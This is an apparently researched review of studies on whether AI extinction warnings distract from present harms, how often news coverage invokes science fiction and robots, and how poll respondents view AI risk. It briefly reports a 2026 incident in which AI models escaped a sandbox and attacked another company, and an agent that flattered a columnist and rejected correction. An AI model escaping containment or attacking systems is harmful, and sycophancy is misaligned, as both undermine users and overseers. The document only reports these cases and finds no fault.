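Bory and colleagues worry that strong narratives push weak ones aside. One of their examples is the open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months and warned of nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Bory and colleagues fear that such warnings take attention away from discrimination, fake images and the copying of artists' work. They argue from examples and do not measure attention.

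The distinction between strong and weak stories has also become harder to apply. Bory and colleagues wrote that all existing AI was limited to particular domains, which no longer describes general-purpose models well. When OpenAI's models escaped from their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, people could tell the same event as a strong story about a rogue AI or a weak one about a current product cheating on a test. The attack was itself a present harm, so warning people about it could not distract them from such harms.

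The charge that talk of AI doomsday distracts from present harms became prominent in 2023, when an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line and disputes it. The UK's House of Lords also said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. More recently, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, directs the charge at technology executives, while Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, doubts that people who work in AI are reliable commentators at all. The title of Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*,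 quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick.

These critics object to warnings of extinction, whereas Hermann wrote about fiction. Evidence that warnings distract people would not show that films do, and the best experiments so far have tested only the warnings.

### Headlines about extinction

If the critics are right about individual readers, people who have just read about extinction should care less about bias or job losses than people who have not. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

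Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, about either AI as an existential risk, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*.

Depending on the experiment, participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened.

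The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the same headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
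| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its P value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, a few could look significant by chance.

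Six of the seven changes are increases, although only the one in February is clearly distinguishable from zero. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, when people who had read about extinction thought, as the critics predicted, that immediate harms would matter less. That fall narrowly misses significance after the adjustment, and the larger experiment in June did not find it again. The true effect in June could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect is still possible, but one as large as in May is unlikely.

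In the June experiment, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Public opinion may have moved since then. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. Nobody has repeated the experiments with this more worried public.

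A blog post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, explains the result in economic terms. Butter and margarine are substitutes because people who buy more of one tend to buy less of the other, while printers and ink are complements because people who buy more of one tend to buy more of the other. Worries about AI could well be complements, since anyone who comes to believe that AI is powerful enough to threaten humanity has more reason to believe that it could take their job. The increase in February fits this explanation, but the June experiment did not clearly confirm it. The post also notes that Hoes called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper, so any bias she had was unlikely to favour people who warn about that risk.

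The idea of extinction may not draw much public attention away from other concerns anyway. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about existential risk have not mobilised people for long, and that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health.

The experiments provide limited evidence about the effect of films, because participants read short news texts instead of watching films and answered straight away. The main results also come from ratings, which let a participant give nine out of ten to both extinction and bias. Editors and parliaments have limited space and time to divide between the two. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

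### Limited time and money

The charge is harder to dismiss for institutions than for individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leaves open whether there are effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

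*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the institutional version of the charge into steps. Talk of extinction is said to increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy debates, help companies steer discussion towards the future, and lead politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. These effects are then said to distract from present harms.

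Swoboda and colleagues find little support for most of these steps. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear of extinction does. Politicians still addressed present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Online searches about AI ethics held steady or grew, as did funding for organisations in that field.

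They concede that there could be some distraction, because the two kinds of risk sometimes call for different work. Removing biased material from training data, for example, may do little to prevent a takeover. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter. Readers can check the argument for themselves, but his affiliation is relevant when judging the choice of examples.

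The examples show that governments can deal with present harms while people are talking about extinction, but not what governments would have done without that talk. Biden might have issued a stricter order on bias, for example, and nobody could tell that from the order he did issue. A better test would measure the hours and money that several parliaments or funding bodies gave to present harms before and after a sudden rise in warnings about extinction. Comparing these bodies with similar ones that heard fewer warnings would help to rule out other causes.

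Bory and colleagues describe a case that doesn't fit their own worry well. In an early draft report, a European Parliament committee suggested that AI could be seen as a fifth element after air, earth, water and fire. Yet the European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines AI dryly as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Its list of high-risk uses includes biometrics, education and border control. Elsewhere, too, Bory and colleagues see strong narratives in speeches and introductions and weak ones in the rules.

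Coverage of extinction does not seem to have taken over newspapers' limited space. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists focused on tangible harms to society and gave misinformation more prominence than academic papers on AI risk did.

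## How much does news coverage of AI rely on science fiction and on talk of extinction?

Others share Yudkowsky's complaint that journalists put the Terminator on every article about AI. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford, writes that many computer scientists say in private that coverage is relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots". Nielsen thinks they are mostly wrong. Such articles exist, some with a still from a *Terminator* film, but most research has found that coverage follows the technology industry's lead and is positive about AI, often uncritically.

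Researchers test complaints like this by content analysis, in which they choose a set of articles or pictures, define categories and count the items in each. They need to count references to fiction and talk of extinction separately, because an article can contain one without the other. Both are a small part of the coverage, but how small depends a great deal on what researchers compare them with.

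### Robots in the pictures

The campaign group Better Images of AI invites people to search online for "AI images" and see that the results are mostly humanoid robots and other science fiction imagery. But these results come from the whole web, including advertisements and picture agencies, so they don't show what newspapers print.

*More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, by Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, examined 818 pictures from 589 articles in six national newspapers and magazines in Germany. The articles had "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the headline or subtitle and appeared either in 2019 or in the twelve months from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Coders listed the objects in each picture, and one picture could contain several.

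People made up 44% of the objects in 2019 and 45% in 2022–23. They were usually the people the article was about, often scientists, managers or artists. The share of robots fell from 16% to 7%, while the share of computers rose from 9% to 13%. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues suggest that contact with ChatGPT led journalists to think of AI as an everyday computer program instead of a human-like machine.

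These are shares of objects, but the complaint is about pictures. In the later period, the coders listed 1,009 objects in 668 pictures, and 67 of the objects were robots, so at most 10% of the pictures showed a robot. In 2019 there were about 35 robots in 150 pictures, so at most 23% showed one. The Terminator can't have appeared in more pictures than robots did, but the published figures don't show how often it appeared because they include no separate share for images from science fiction. In the later period, 97% of the robots were humanoid, up from 80% in 2019.

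Critics mainly object to pictures that don't match the text. One compares a robot above an article about chatbots to a photo of a pear above an article about apples. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues found few such mismatches. Only 8% of articles on generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, had a robot picture. Robots most often illustrated articles on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and were also used as a symbol for AI in general. The researchers count the pictures with reinforcement learning articles as a good match because roboticists use the technique. That judgment is generous, since reinforcement learning is also used for programs that have nothing to do with robots, such as those that learn board games.

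Earlier research on pictures had mixed results. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues cite a comparison in which people appeared in 72% of the AI pictures in *The New York Times* and 85% of those in *China Daily*. They also cite an automated study of articles from the website AI Topics, where robots were the most common type of image and became more common between 2015 and 2019. The six German titles are all serious publications, and tabloids were left out because they had too few illustrated articles on AI, so the German result may not hold for tabloids or specialist technology websites.

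### Killer robots in the text

In a much larger study, *Contending Frames* (2021), Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology searched 7.9 million articles that 325 US news sources published between 2012 and 2020. They found 125,567 that mentioned AI and searched these for the typical vocabulary of four frames. "Competition" presents AI as a race between countries or companies, "world without work" as a replacement for human labour, "economic gold rush" as a source of enormous wealth, and "killer robots" as the basis of autonomous weapons.

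The "killer robots" frame occurred 480 times, in about 0.4% of the articles that mentioned AI. The competition frame occurred 1,702 times, "world without work" 688 times and "gold rush" 670 times. The killer robots frame peaked in 2015, when it was almost as common as competition, and its share had fallen to 0.2% by 2020.

The search terms make it hard to tell what those 480 articles were about. They included "killer robots" and "slaughterbots", but also "laws of war", "human control", "threat to humanity" and "existential risk". An article on international law would count, as would one about extinction that never mentioned weapons, but not one that joked about Skynet without using any of the terms. More than 95% of the AI articles used none of the four frames, and many of these were financial news.

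Outlets also differed widely, as the table shows for six of them.

| Outlet | Killer robots | Competition | World without work | Economic gold rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR Newswire | 27 | 380 | 56 | 208 |
| Forbes | 43 | 230 | 81 | 96 |
| CNN | 55 | 119 | 58 | 17 |
| The New York Times | 121 | 105 | 79 | 7 |
| Wired | 15 | 22 | 4 | 3 |
| Slate | 16 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

PR Newswire distributes press releases, and a company announcing a product has little reason to mention killer robots. But in *The New York Times*, killer robots was the most common of the four frames, and the paper accounted for a quarter of the frame's occurrences. Regular readers of *The New York Times* or *Slate* had some reason to think of killer robots as a leading theme, even though the frame was rare in the American press as a whole.

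Business influence on the news helps to explain why such coverage was rare. Nielsen cites a 2018 analysis of the British press in which nearly 60% of articles on AI dealt with the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) studied Swiss, German, British and American newspapers, including tabloids, from November 2020 to November 2022. It found that journalists mostly wrote about progress and economic consequences, and that most of the opinions they reported were favourable.

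### Films by name

In *From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis at the University of Delaware, Obozintsev (2018) counted journalists' references to fiction directly, which a search for "killer robots" doesn't do. Coverage from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, *USA Today* and CNN between 2007 and 2017 included 632 items with "artificial intelligence" in the headline or opening. Obozintsev sampled a tenth of them at random, or 64 items.

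Nine of the 64 articles (14%) named a fictional AI or a story about one. With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 25%. The *Terminator* films came up four times and HAL three times, generally where they suited the subject. The Terminator appeared in articles about autonomous weapons, one of which called the military's debate over how much independence to give them "The Terminator Conundrum". HAL appeared in articles about machines that might sound or think like people.

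Obozintsev also counted 21 items that presented AI as a danger that could get out of hand, a frame named after Pandora's box, and 43 that presented it as social progress. An item could count as both. Only five of the 21 alarming items referred to fiction. The figure of 21 is uncertain because the two coders' agreement on this frame was weak.

The thesis also included an experiment on whether these frames influence readers. In it, 176 students each read one of four versions of a *New York Times* article about software that recognises emotions. The versions described the benefits, the dangers, both or neither. Students who read about both felt the most hopeful and enthusiastic. The frames had no other detectable effect, whether on fear, judgements of safety or general opinions of AI.

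This result is weak evidence that balanced articles make people hopeful. Obozintsev ran 36 tests, so chance alone would produce about two "significant" results on average, and this experiment produced one. The dangers in the article were also mundane, such as insurers raising fees for customers who seem depressed, so the experiment didn't test how people react to warnings about rogue AI.

When the students were asked to say in their own words what they thought of when they heard or read about AI, most described a threat to humanity, whichever version of the article they had read. Some wrote "Robot apocalypse" or "Skynet / The Terminator movies". The article was about software that watches faces, so the idea of robots must have come from somewhere else. The result also suggests that the content of one article may have little effect on what readers associate with AI.

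### Extinction before and after ChatGPT

In the decade before ChatGPT, American newspaper articles about AI seldom had science fiction or the dangers of AI as their main topic. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) sampled 399 articles published in five newspapers between 2009 and September 2018 and classified each by main topic. The most common topic was business and the economy, with 143 articles. Threats were the main topic of 34 articles (9%), and science fiction of 15 (4%).

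Chuan and colleagues also rated how specifically journalists described each risk. Journalists were fairly specific about misuse, lost jobs and privacy, but vague about threats to human existence. This vagueness may matter more than the small number of articles, because a reader who learns that AI could end humanity, but not how, may well fill in the missing steps from a film.

Extinction was still a marginal topic shortly before ChatGPT's release. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The word "superintelligence" was almost absent, and the few journalists who used it tended to criticise the idea as unrealistic. About 9% of the articles mentioned unforeseen risks or a technology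 running out of control, while 53% pointed out that AI had technical limits or didn't work well enough.

That was a quiet year for AI news in the three newspapers. Coverage had declined since its 2019 peak and didn't rise steeply until 2023. The 208 articles are therefore a good record of the mood just before ChatGPT, but a poor guide to the period after its release.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared news coverage of AI in the six months before ChatGPT's release with coverage in the six months after. The study used 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and *The Times of India*. Software searched the sentences about AI for language about danger, such as risks, warnings, weapons and crime. The share of articles with such language rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

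An article about AI that catches criminals would also count, so two people read 400 of the sentences to see what part AI played. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of them before ChatGPT's release and about two-thirds afterwards. Much of the increase came from concrete worries about fraud and abuse, but the share of sentences about very broad or unspecified threats also nearly doubled, from about 15% to 29%. ChatGPT may not have caused all of this, since the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training also fell in the second period.

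### Extinction as a share of what?

The widest count of AI risks in the news comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched a database of online news for English articles published from January 2022 to October 2024 and obtained the full text of 42,853, from 27 countries. They then used the language model GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described effects of AI, summarise each harm in a sentence, and sort the harms into categories. This produced 47,731 separate harms from 16,312 articles.

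Societal risks, which include lost jobs, deception and interference in elections, appeared in 50.6% of the articles that reported harms. Risks to legal rights, such as bias and loss of privacy, appeared in 32.9%, and existential risks in 7.24%. Environmental risks were the least common of the six categories reported, at 1.86%.

The figure for existential risks is 7.24% of 16,312 articles, or about 1,181, but it is easy to misquote as a share of all news about AI. The same articles would make up a larger or smaller percentage of a different total.

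| Compared with | Number of existential risk items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 16,312 articles that reported a harm | About 1,181 articles | 7.2% |
| 42,853 AI articles collected | About 1,181 articles | 2.8% |
| 47,731 separate harms | 1,647 harms | 3.5% |

The share of articles that mentioned existential risks is 7.2% if one divides by 16,312 articles and 2.8% if one divides by 42,853. Both figures are correct, so people can quote whichever supports their view that the press is obsessed with extinction or ignores it. The lower figure probably understates the share among articles that are about AI, because the search terms included "virtual reality" and "weapons system". About seven times as many articles mentioned societal risks as existential ones, whichever total is used.

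These figures don't show whether journalists write too much or too little about extinction. A reader who thinks extinction is impossible will find 1,181 articles excessive, while one who puts the chance at 10% may be surprised that over 90% of the articles about harm didn't mention it.

The automated sorting was also unreliable. Allaham and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with those of two human coders on 1,060 harms. GPT-4o's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases found with the share of labels that are right, averaged only 0.60 across all categories. It did better on existential risks, finding 36 of the 38 cases the humans had identified, but about a quarter of the harms it labelled existential belonged in other categories. If it made the same mistakes throughout, the true number of existential harms would be about a fifth lower than its count, though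 38 cases are too few for a precise correction.

The instructions that Allaham and colleagues printed in their appendix contain another oddity. They define existential threats as inequalities in access to AI and problems of fairness, which is nearly word for word the definition of a different category. GPT-4o may have ignored the definition and relied on the category's name, or the mistake may exist only in the printed version. GPT-4o's good score on the 38 cases suggests that the error had little effect.

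Zai and colleagues analysed news about AI both by hand and by computer, and found that the software identified topics fairly reliably but often missed context, such as the position a speaker took. A program that counts mentions of extinction could therefore make no distinction between a scientist who predicts it and one who ridicules the prediction.

In the 27-country study, right-wing outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-wing ones, in 9.1% of their articles on harms compared with 6.8%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, a later study by the same researchers, covered six countries over the same period and sorted the harms more accurately, with an F1 score of 0.90. It groups extinction with ordinary failures of AI systems. About 20% of the American articles on harms mentioned something in this group, but that figure would be badly misleading as a measure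 of talk about extinction. Within the group, right-wing American outlets wrote more about mass harm or extinction, while left-wing outlets wrote more about chatbots with weak safeguards.

All of these counts stop by October 2024, so they don't show how journalists covered AI in 2025 or 2026, or whether extinction took up a larger share of the news when public attention to AI risk surged in September 2026. The older figures are a poor basis for guessing because coverage changed quickly. The killer robots frame went from nearly the most common of four frames to the least common in five years, and the share of sampled sentences about unspecified threats doubled within one year.

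### Why the robots seem to be everywhere

People who see robots everywhere and researchers who find that they make up a small share of the objects in pictures can both be right. In the German publications, robots fell from 16% to 7% of the objects in pictures. But the number of robots nearly doubled, from about 35 to 67, because the six titles printed more than four times as many pictures with their articles on AI.

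The wording of articles followed the same pattern. Ryazanov and colleagues collected an average of 132 articles a month before ChatGPT's release and 842 a month afterwards. If 37.7% of the earlier articles and 44.8% of the later ones contained language about danger, the number of such articles rose more than sevenfold, from about 50 a month to about 377, although their share rose by only seven percentage points. The true increase may be smaller, since the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages.

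Critics may also be thinking only of pictures that try to show AI itself, which would exclude a portrait of a chief executive. In the German study, attempts to show AI itself made up 37% of the objects in 2019 and 23% in 2022–23. Robots therefore made up about 43% of these attempts in 2019 and 30% in 2022–23.

People probably overestimate the number further when they rely on memory. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues cite research in which pictures attracted more attention than text, were easy to remember, and often prevailed when the two conflicted. A metal skull is presumably easier to remember than a portrait of a manager, so someone who saw one picture of a skull and nine of managers last month may recall only the skull.

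Headlines can also mislead. *The Washington Post* used the headline "Movie Tips from Your Robot Overlords", a joke about a robot takeover, for a cheerful article about a program that recommends films. Obozintsev, who read the whole article, classed it as a story of social progress. Similarly, Chuan and colleagues noticed that in articles about ethics, journalists often raised a general worry in the title or opening paragraph and then did not discuss it in any detail.

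A study cited by Nielsen found that British headlines about AI swung between promises that it would solve society's problems and warnings of imminent danger, whereas most studies of AI coverage in general have found it largely positive. This suggests that headlines are more dramatic than the articles below them, but doesn't prove it, because the studies looked at different articles. A proper test would code the picture, headline and text of the same articles separately. It would also give more weight to articles with more readers, since all of these studies count a front-page story the same as one that hardly anybody opened.

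## Does sounding like science fiction make a warning seem unserious?

Counting robots and headlines in news coverage measures what journalists print, but not whether readers believe it. According to people who say that fiction discredits warnings about AI, a warning that an AI system could escape human control reminds a listener of a film. The listener knows that the film is entertainment and treats the warning as entertainment too, without examining the argument for it. The claim and the person who made it both lose standing. Other experts notice this and avoid the subject to protect their own reputations. One name for this is *science-fictionalisation*, which means treating a real issue as science fiction, so that it seems unfit for serious attention.

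If experts do stay away, the subject looks even more like fantasy to the next listener, because few respected people work on it. A scientist who expects colleagues to laugh will keep quiet even if none of them would have. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have met the same embarrassment, which they call the *giggle factor*. Ordinary people could therefore take warnings about AI seriously while many professionals still avoid the subject.

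### Cambridge in 2012

An early example is how the press covered the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. The plans they announced in November 2012 included research on engineered diseases, climate change and nuclear war as well as AI. The BBC's headline was "Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied", and other outlets mentioned the Terminator.

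Price told reporters that people tended to see the subject as flaky, and that the founders wanted respectable scientists to take it up. In an essay for *The New York Times* in early 2013, Price recalled first discussing it with Tallinn in a taxi in Copenhagen. Tallinn said that in his more pessimistic moments he thought an accident with AI was more likely to kill him than cancer or heart disease. Price had heard such ideas before, but never from anyone with so much practical experience of software. In this case Tallinn's good reputation made a strange claim more credible, and survived his making it.

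Price later described a "reputation trap", using the example of cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can happen near room temperature. Most physicists dismissed the field after other laboratories failed to reproduce a famous 1989 result. In Price's account, scientists now avoid it because anyone who takes an interest loses credibility, so nobody with a good reputation checks whether the dismissal was right. Price argued that warnings of catastrophe can fall into the same trap, and that wrongly dismissing one may do enormous harm.

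Cold fusion is an awkward example, though, because a field can deserve its bad reputation. Scientists also avoid astrology, and hardly anyone thinks they are missing something. To show that a subject is in a trap, one needs some reason to think it deserves attention other than the fact that scientists avoid it.

The Cambridge case is good evidence that journalists thought of films, since they picked robots out of a list that included nuclear war, but weaker evidence that the films did any damage. The centre opened, and in 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, gave Cambridge £10 million for a second centre, on the future of AI, with Price as its academic director. But the first centre's founders included a Cambridge professor and the Astronomer Royal, whose reputations could withstand a silly headline. A doctoral student might have read the same headline and chosen another topic, and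 nobody would have recorded that choice.

### A changed setting and a changed word

The closest experiments are about literature. In two experiments published in 2017, Chris Gavaler, who teaches English, and the psychologist Dan Johnson examined whether readers treat science fiction differently from realistic stories. Some participants read a story with a contemporary setting, and others read the same story with a science fiction setting. Some versions also included explanatory statements, while others left readers to work out more for themselves.

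Readers of the science fiction versions thought the story had less literary merit. They put less effort into working out what the characters were thinking and more into understanding the story's world. They also understood the story less well, however much effort they made.

Someone who recognises a film plot in a warning about AI might likewise stop paying attention. But changing the setting alters many words at once, and an unfamiliar world is harder to follow. The readers may have understood less simply because they had more to take in.

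Gavaler and Johnson's 2019 follow-up, *The literary genre effect*, largely removed this problem by using two versions of a story that differed by a single word, which made one of them science fiction. Participants read one version after being told to expect a story of either high or low literary merit. This time readers of the two versions did not differ in how they rated the story, how well they understood it, or how much effort they put into its characters and plot. The only difference was that readers of the science fiction version made more effort to imagine its world, and those who made the most effort were also the most absorbed.

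The follow-up counts against the idea that readers stop paying attention as soon as they notice the genre. But one word is a weak cue, and a single experiment that finds no difference can't rule out a small effect. Together the experiments suggest that strange content causes readers more trouble than the genre itself. If the same is true of warnings about AI, a passing mention of Skynet may do less harm than a detailed scenario full of unfamiliar machines.

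That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, because none of the participants had to decide whether anything was true. Literary merit is different from credibility, so a reader can think a thriller about a hacked power station is badly written and still finish it worried about power stations.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that labels a factual claim about AI "science fiction" and measures whether people believe it less. Carpenter varied the phrase "killer robots", and Bingaman and colleagues varied pictures of Skynet, but both measured opinions of the technology, not of the person giving the warning.

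The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. One group could read a scientist's account of a model that resisted shutdown. A second group could read the same account with a remark by the scientist that it sounds like science fiction, and a third could read it with a critic's remark dismissing it as science fiction. Both versions are needed because readers may react differently when the scientist makes the comparison than when a critic does. Everyone would rate how likely the danger was and how competent the scientist seemed. With about 400 people in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in ratings of a fifth of a standard deviation, which is usually considered a small effect.

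### The arguments of autumn 2026

In September 2026, critics had a new occasion to compare warnings about AI to science fiction. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post about the public reaction, reports that the heads of several AI companies then called for slower development, while President Trump called fears of extinction a hoax.

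Many of the sceptical replies mentioned *The Terminator*, but most of their arguments did not depend on the film. One example is R Street Institute's *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026), a newspaper column by Steven Greenhut that the institute, an American think tank, republished. The title makes the worry sound silly, but Greenhut is more uneasy in the column itself. He found a conversation with an AI agent "downright creepy" because it flattered him, turned harsh when he asked it to stop, and refused to accept a correction about a book he had written. He also compares a report on 1,664 incidents in which people lost control of AI systems to the scene before Skynet becomes self-aware, but does not conclude that the report is wrong.

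Greenhut mainly argues that legislators who struggle to modernise the computers that handle driving licences have no chance of controlling systems that even their makers don't understand. In his view, new laws will produce lawsuits, delay useful products and protect large companies from small competitors. This is a serious objection to regulation, and it has nothing to do with science fiction. But it is a poor reason to "chill", because if nobody can control these systems, people have more reason to worry about them.

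In *Will AI destroy humanity?*, the journalist Rich Lowry (2026) argues that apocalyptic scenarios are implausible partly because people know how *The Terminator* ends, and so are unlikely to give an AI control of nuclear weapons. Unusually, he treats the film as a warning that worked. It may well have made generals more careful, but his argument covers only dangers that begin with a deliberate decision to hand over power. Nobody at OpenAI decided to let its agents attack Hugging Face in July 2026. Greenhut's column also lists routes to disaster that don't require anyone to give an AI control of missiles, such as engineered diseases and attacks on infrastructure.

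The summary of The Patriot Post's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2026), published the same day, credited the genre with some foresight but added that "we are not living in the plot of The Terminator". That is true, but Coxon hadn't said we were. As Lowry quotes him, Coxon warned of systems that could hack anything and "acquire real power and resources", which is close to the argument from instrumental convergence. This kind of reply depends most on the warning's resemblance to fiction, and showing that a film's plot is unlikely doesn't answer the warning itself.

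The science writer Philip Ball uses "fantasies" in the title of his September essay, but his objections are about evidence. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, Coxon pointed to the OpenAI accident, which newspaper readers already knew about. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether Coxon had any other evidence. He also complains that nobody asked how Hubinger had arrived at 10%, which seemed to have no basis. Both criticisms are fair, although the lack of a method is just as much a problem for anyone who gives a very low figure.

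Ball also objects to reports that the model had "gone rogue", which made it sound like a "silicon serial killer". According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, the safeguards against hacking were off and engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet. Human operators could have stopped the model if they had been watching. Ball reasonably wants the company held responsible. But although the company's carelessness explains how the model got out, it doesn't explain why the model then attacked another company.

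In October, Ball went further, arguing in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by "capitalising on a long cultural history of narratives" about intelligent machines. In his account, Silicon Valley has promoted the idea of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and the public has learned to respond to their warnings with awe. Ball points out that Bostrom, Hawking and Yudkowsky had given similar warnings for years, and asks why a junior researcher's posts had so much more impact. He tentatively suggests that people were already uneasy about how fast AI was advancing.

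This is almost the opposite of science-fictionalisation. Ball thinks the old stories make people believe warnings too easily, while those who give the warnings complain that the stories make people dismiss them too easily. Both sides think fiction matters, but neither has measured the effect it describes. Even if Ball is right about why people believe the warnings, the warnings could still be true, just as a film about a danger is no evidence against that danger.

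In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, the columnist Michael Hiltzik (2026) describes extinction by AI as a scenario "once chiefly identified with the Terminator movies" that people now connect with real episodes of AI systems escaping control. He thinks the danger comes from the humans behind the systems. That view doesn't depend on the films, and it is compatible with most of the evidence about those episodes.

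The most prominent sceptic in the industry was Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips most AI companies use. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026) reports him calling predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years irresponsible and not based on science. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’* (Ruberry, 2026) quotes similar language. Calling a forecast a "narrative" and contrasting it with science comes close to calling it fiction, and lets the speaker dismiss it without saying which step of the argument is wrong.

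Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that Huang also put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% and suspected AI leaders of ulterior motives. Asking for better science is a fair reply to Hubinger's 10%, but it is an equally fair reply to 0%, a much more confident claim. The argument about motives also applies to Huang, whose company sells more chips if development continues at full speed.

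These articles show that writers still use films to mock or illustrate warnings about AI, but not how readers respond. An editor may choose a headline about Terminators because it is funny, and a reader who sees only the headline reads the joke but not Greenhut's argument about regulation.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Large numbers of Americans say they believe AI could destroy humanity, which suggests that resembling a film is not enough to discredit a warning. In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 adults, and 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles. In September 2026, days after Coxon's resignation, the polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced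 AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

Two other polls that year covered related questions. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey the American magazine ran before the September warnings. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out at the end of September.

| Poll | Date | What people said | Share |
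|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico | September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

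The figures range from 27% to 73%, probably mostly because the questions differed. A person can be concerned about something unlikely, and a "moderate risk" could mean one chance in two or one in fifty. Politico's figure is 37% if we count only people who said the risk was significant or the outcome almost certain. The Argument surveyed registered voters and the others surveyed adults, but that is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

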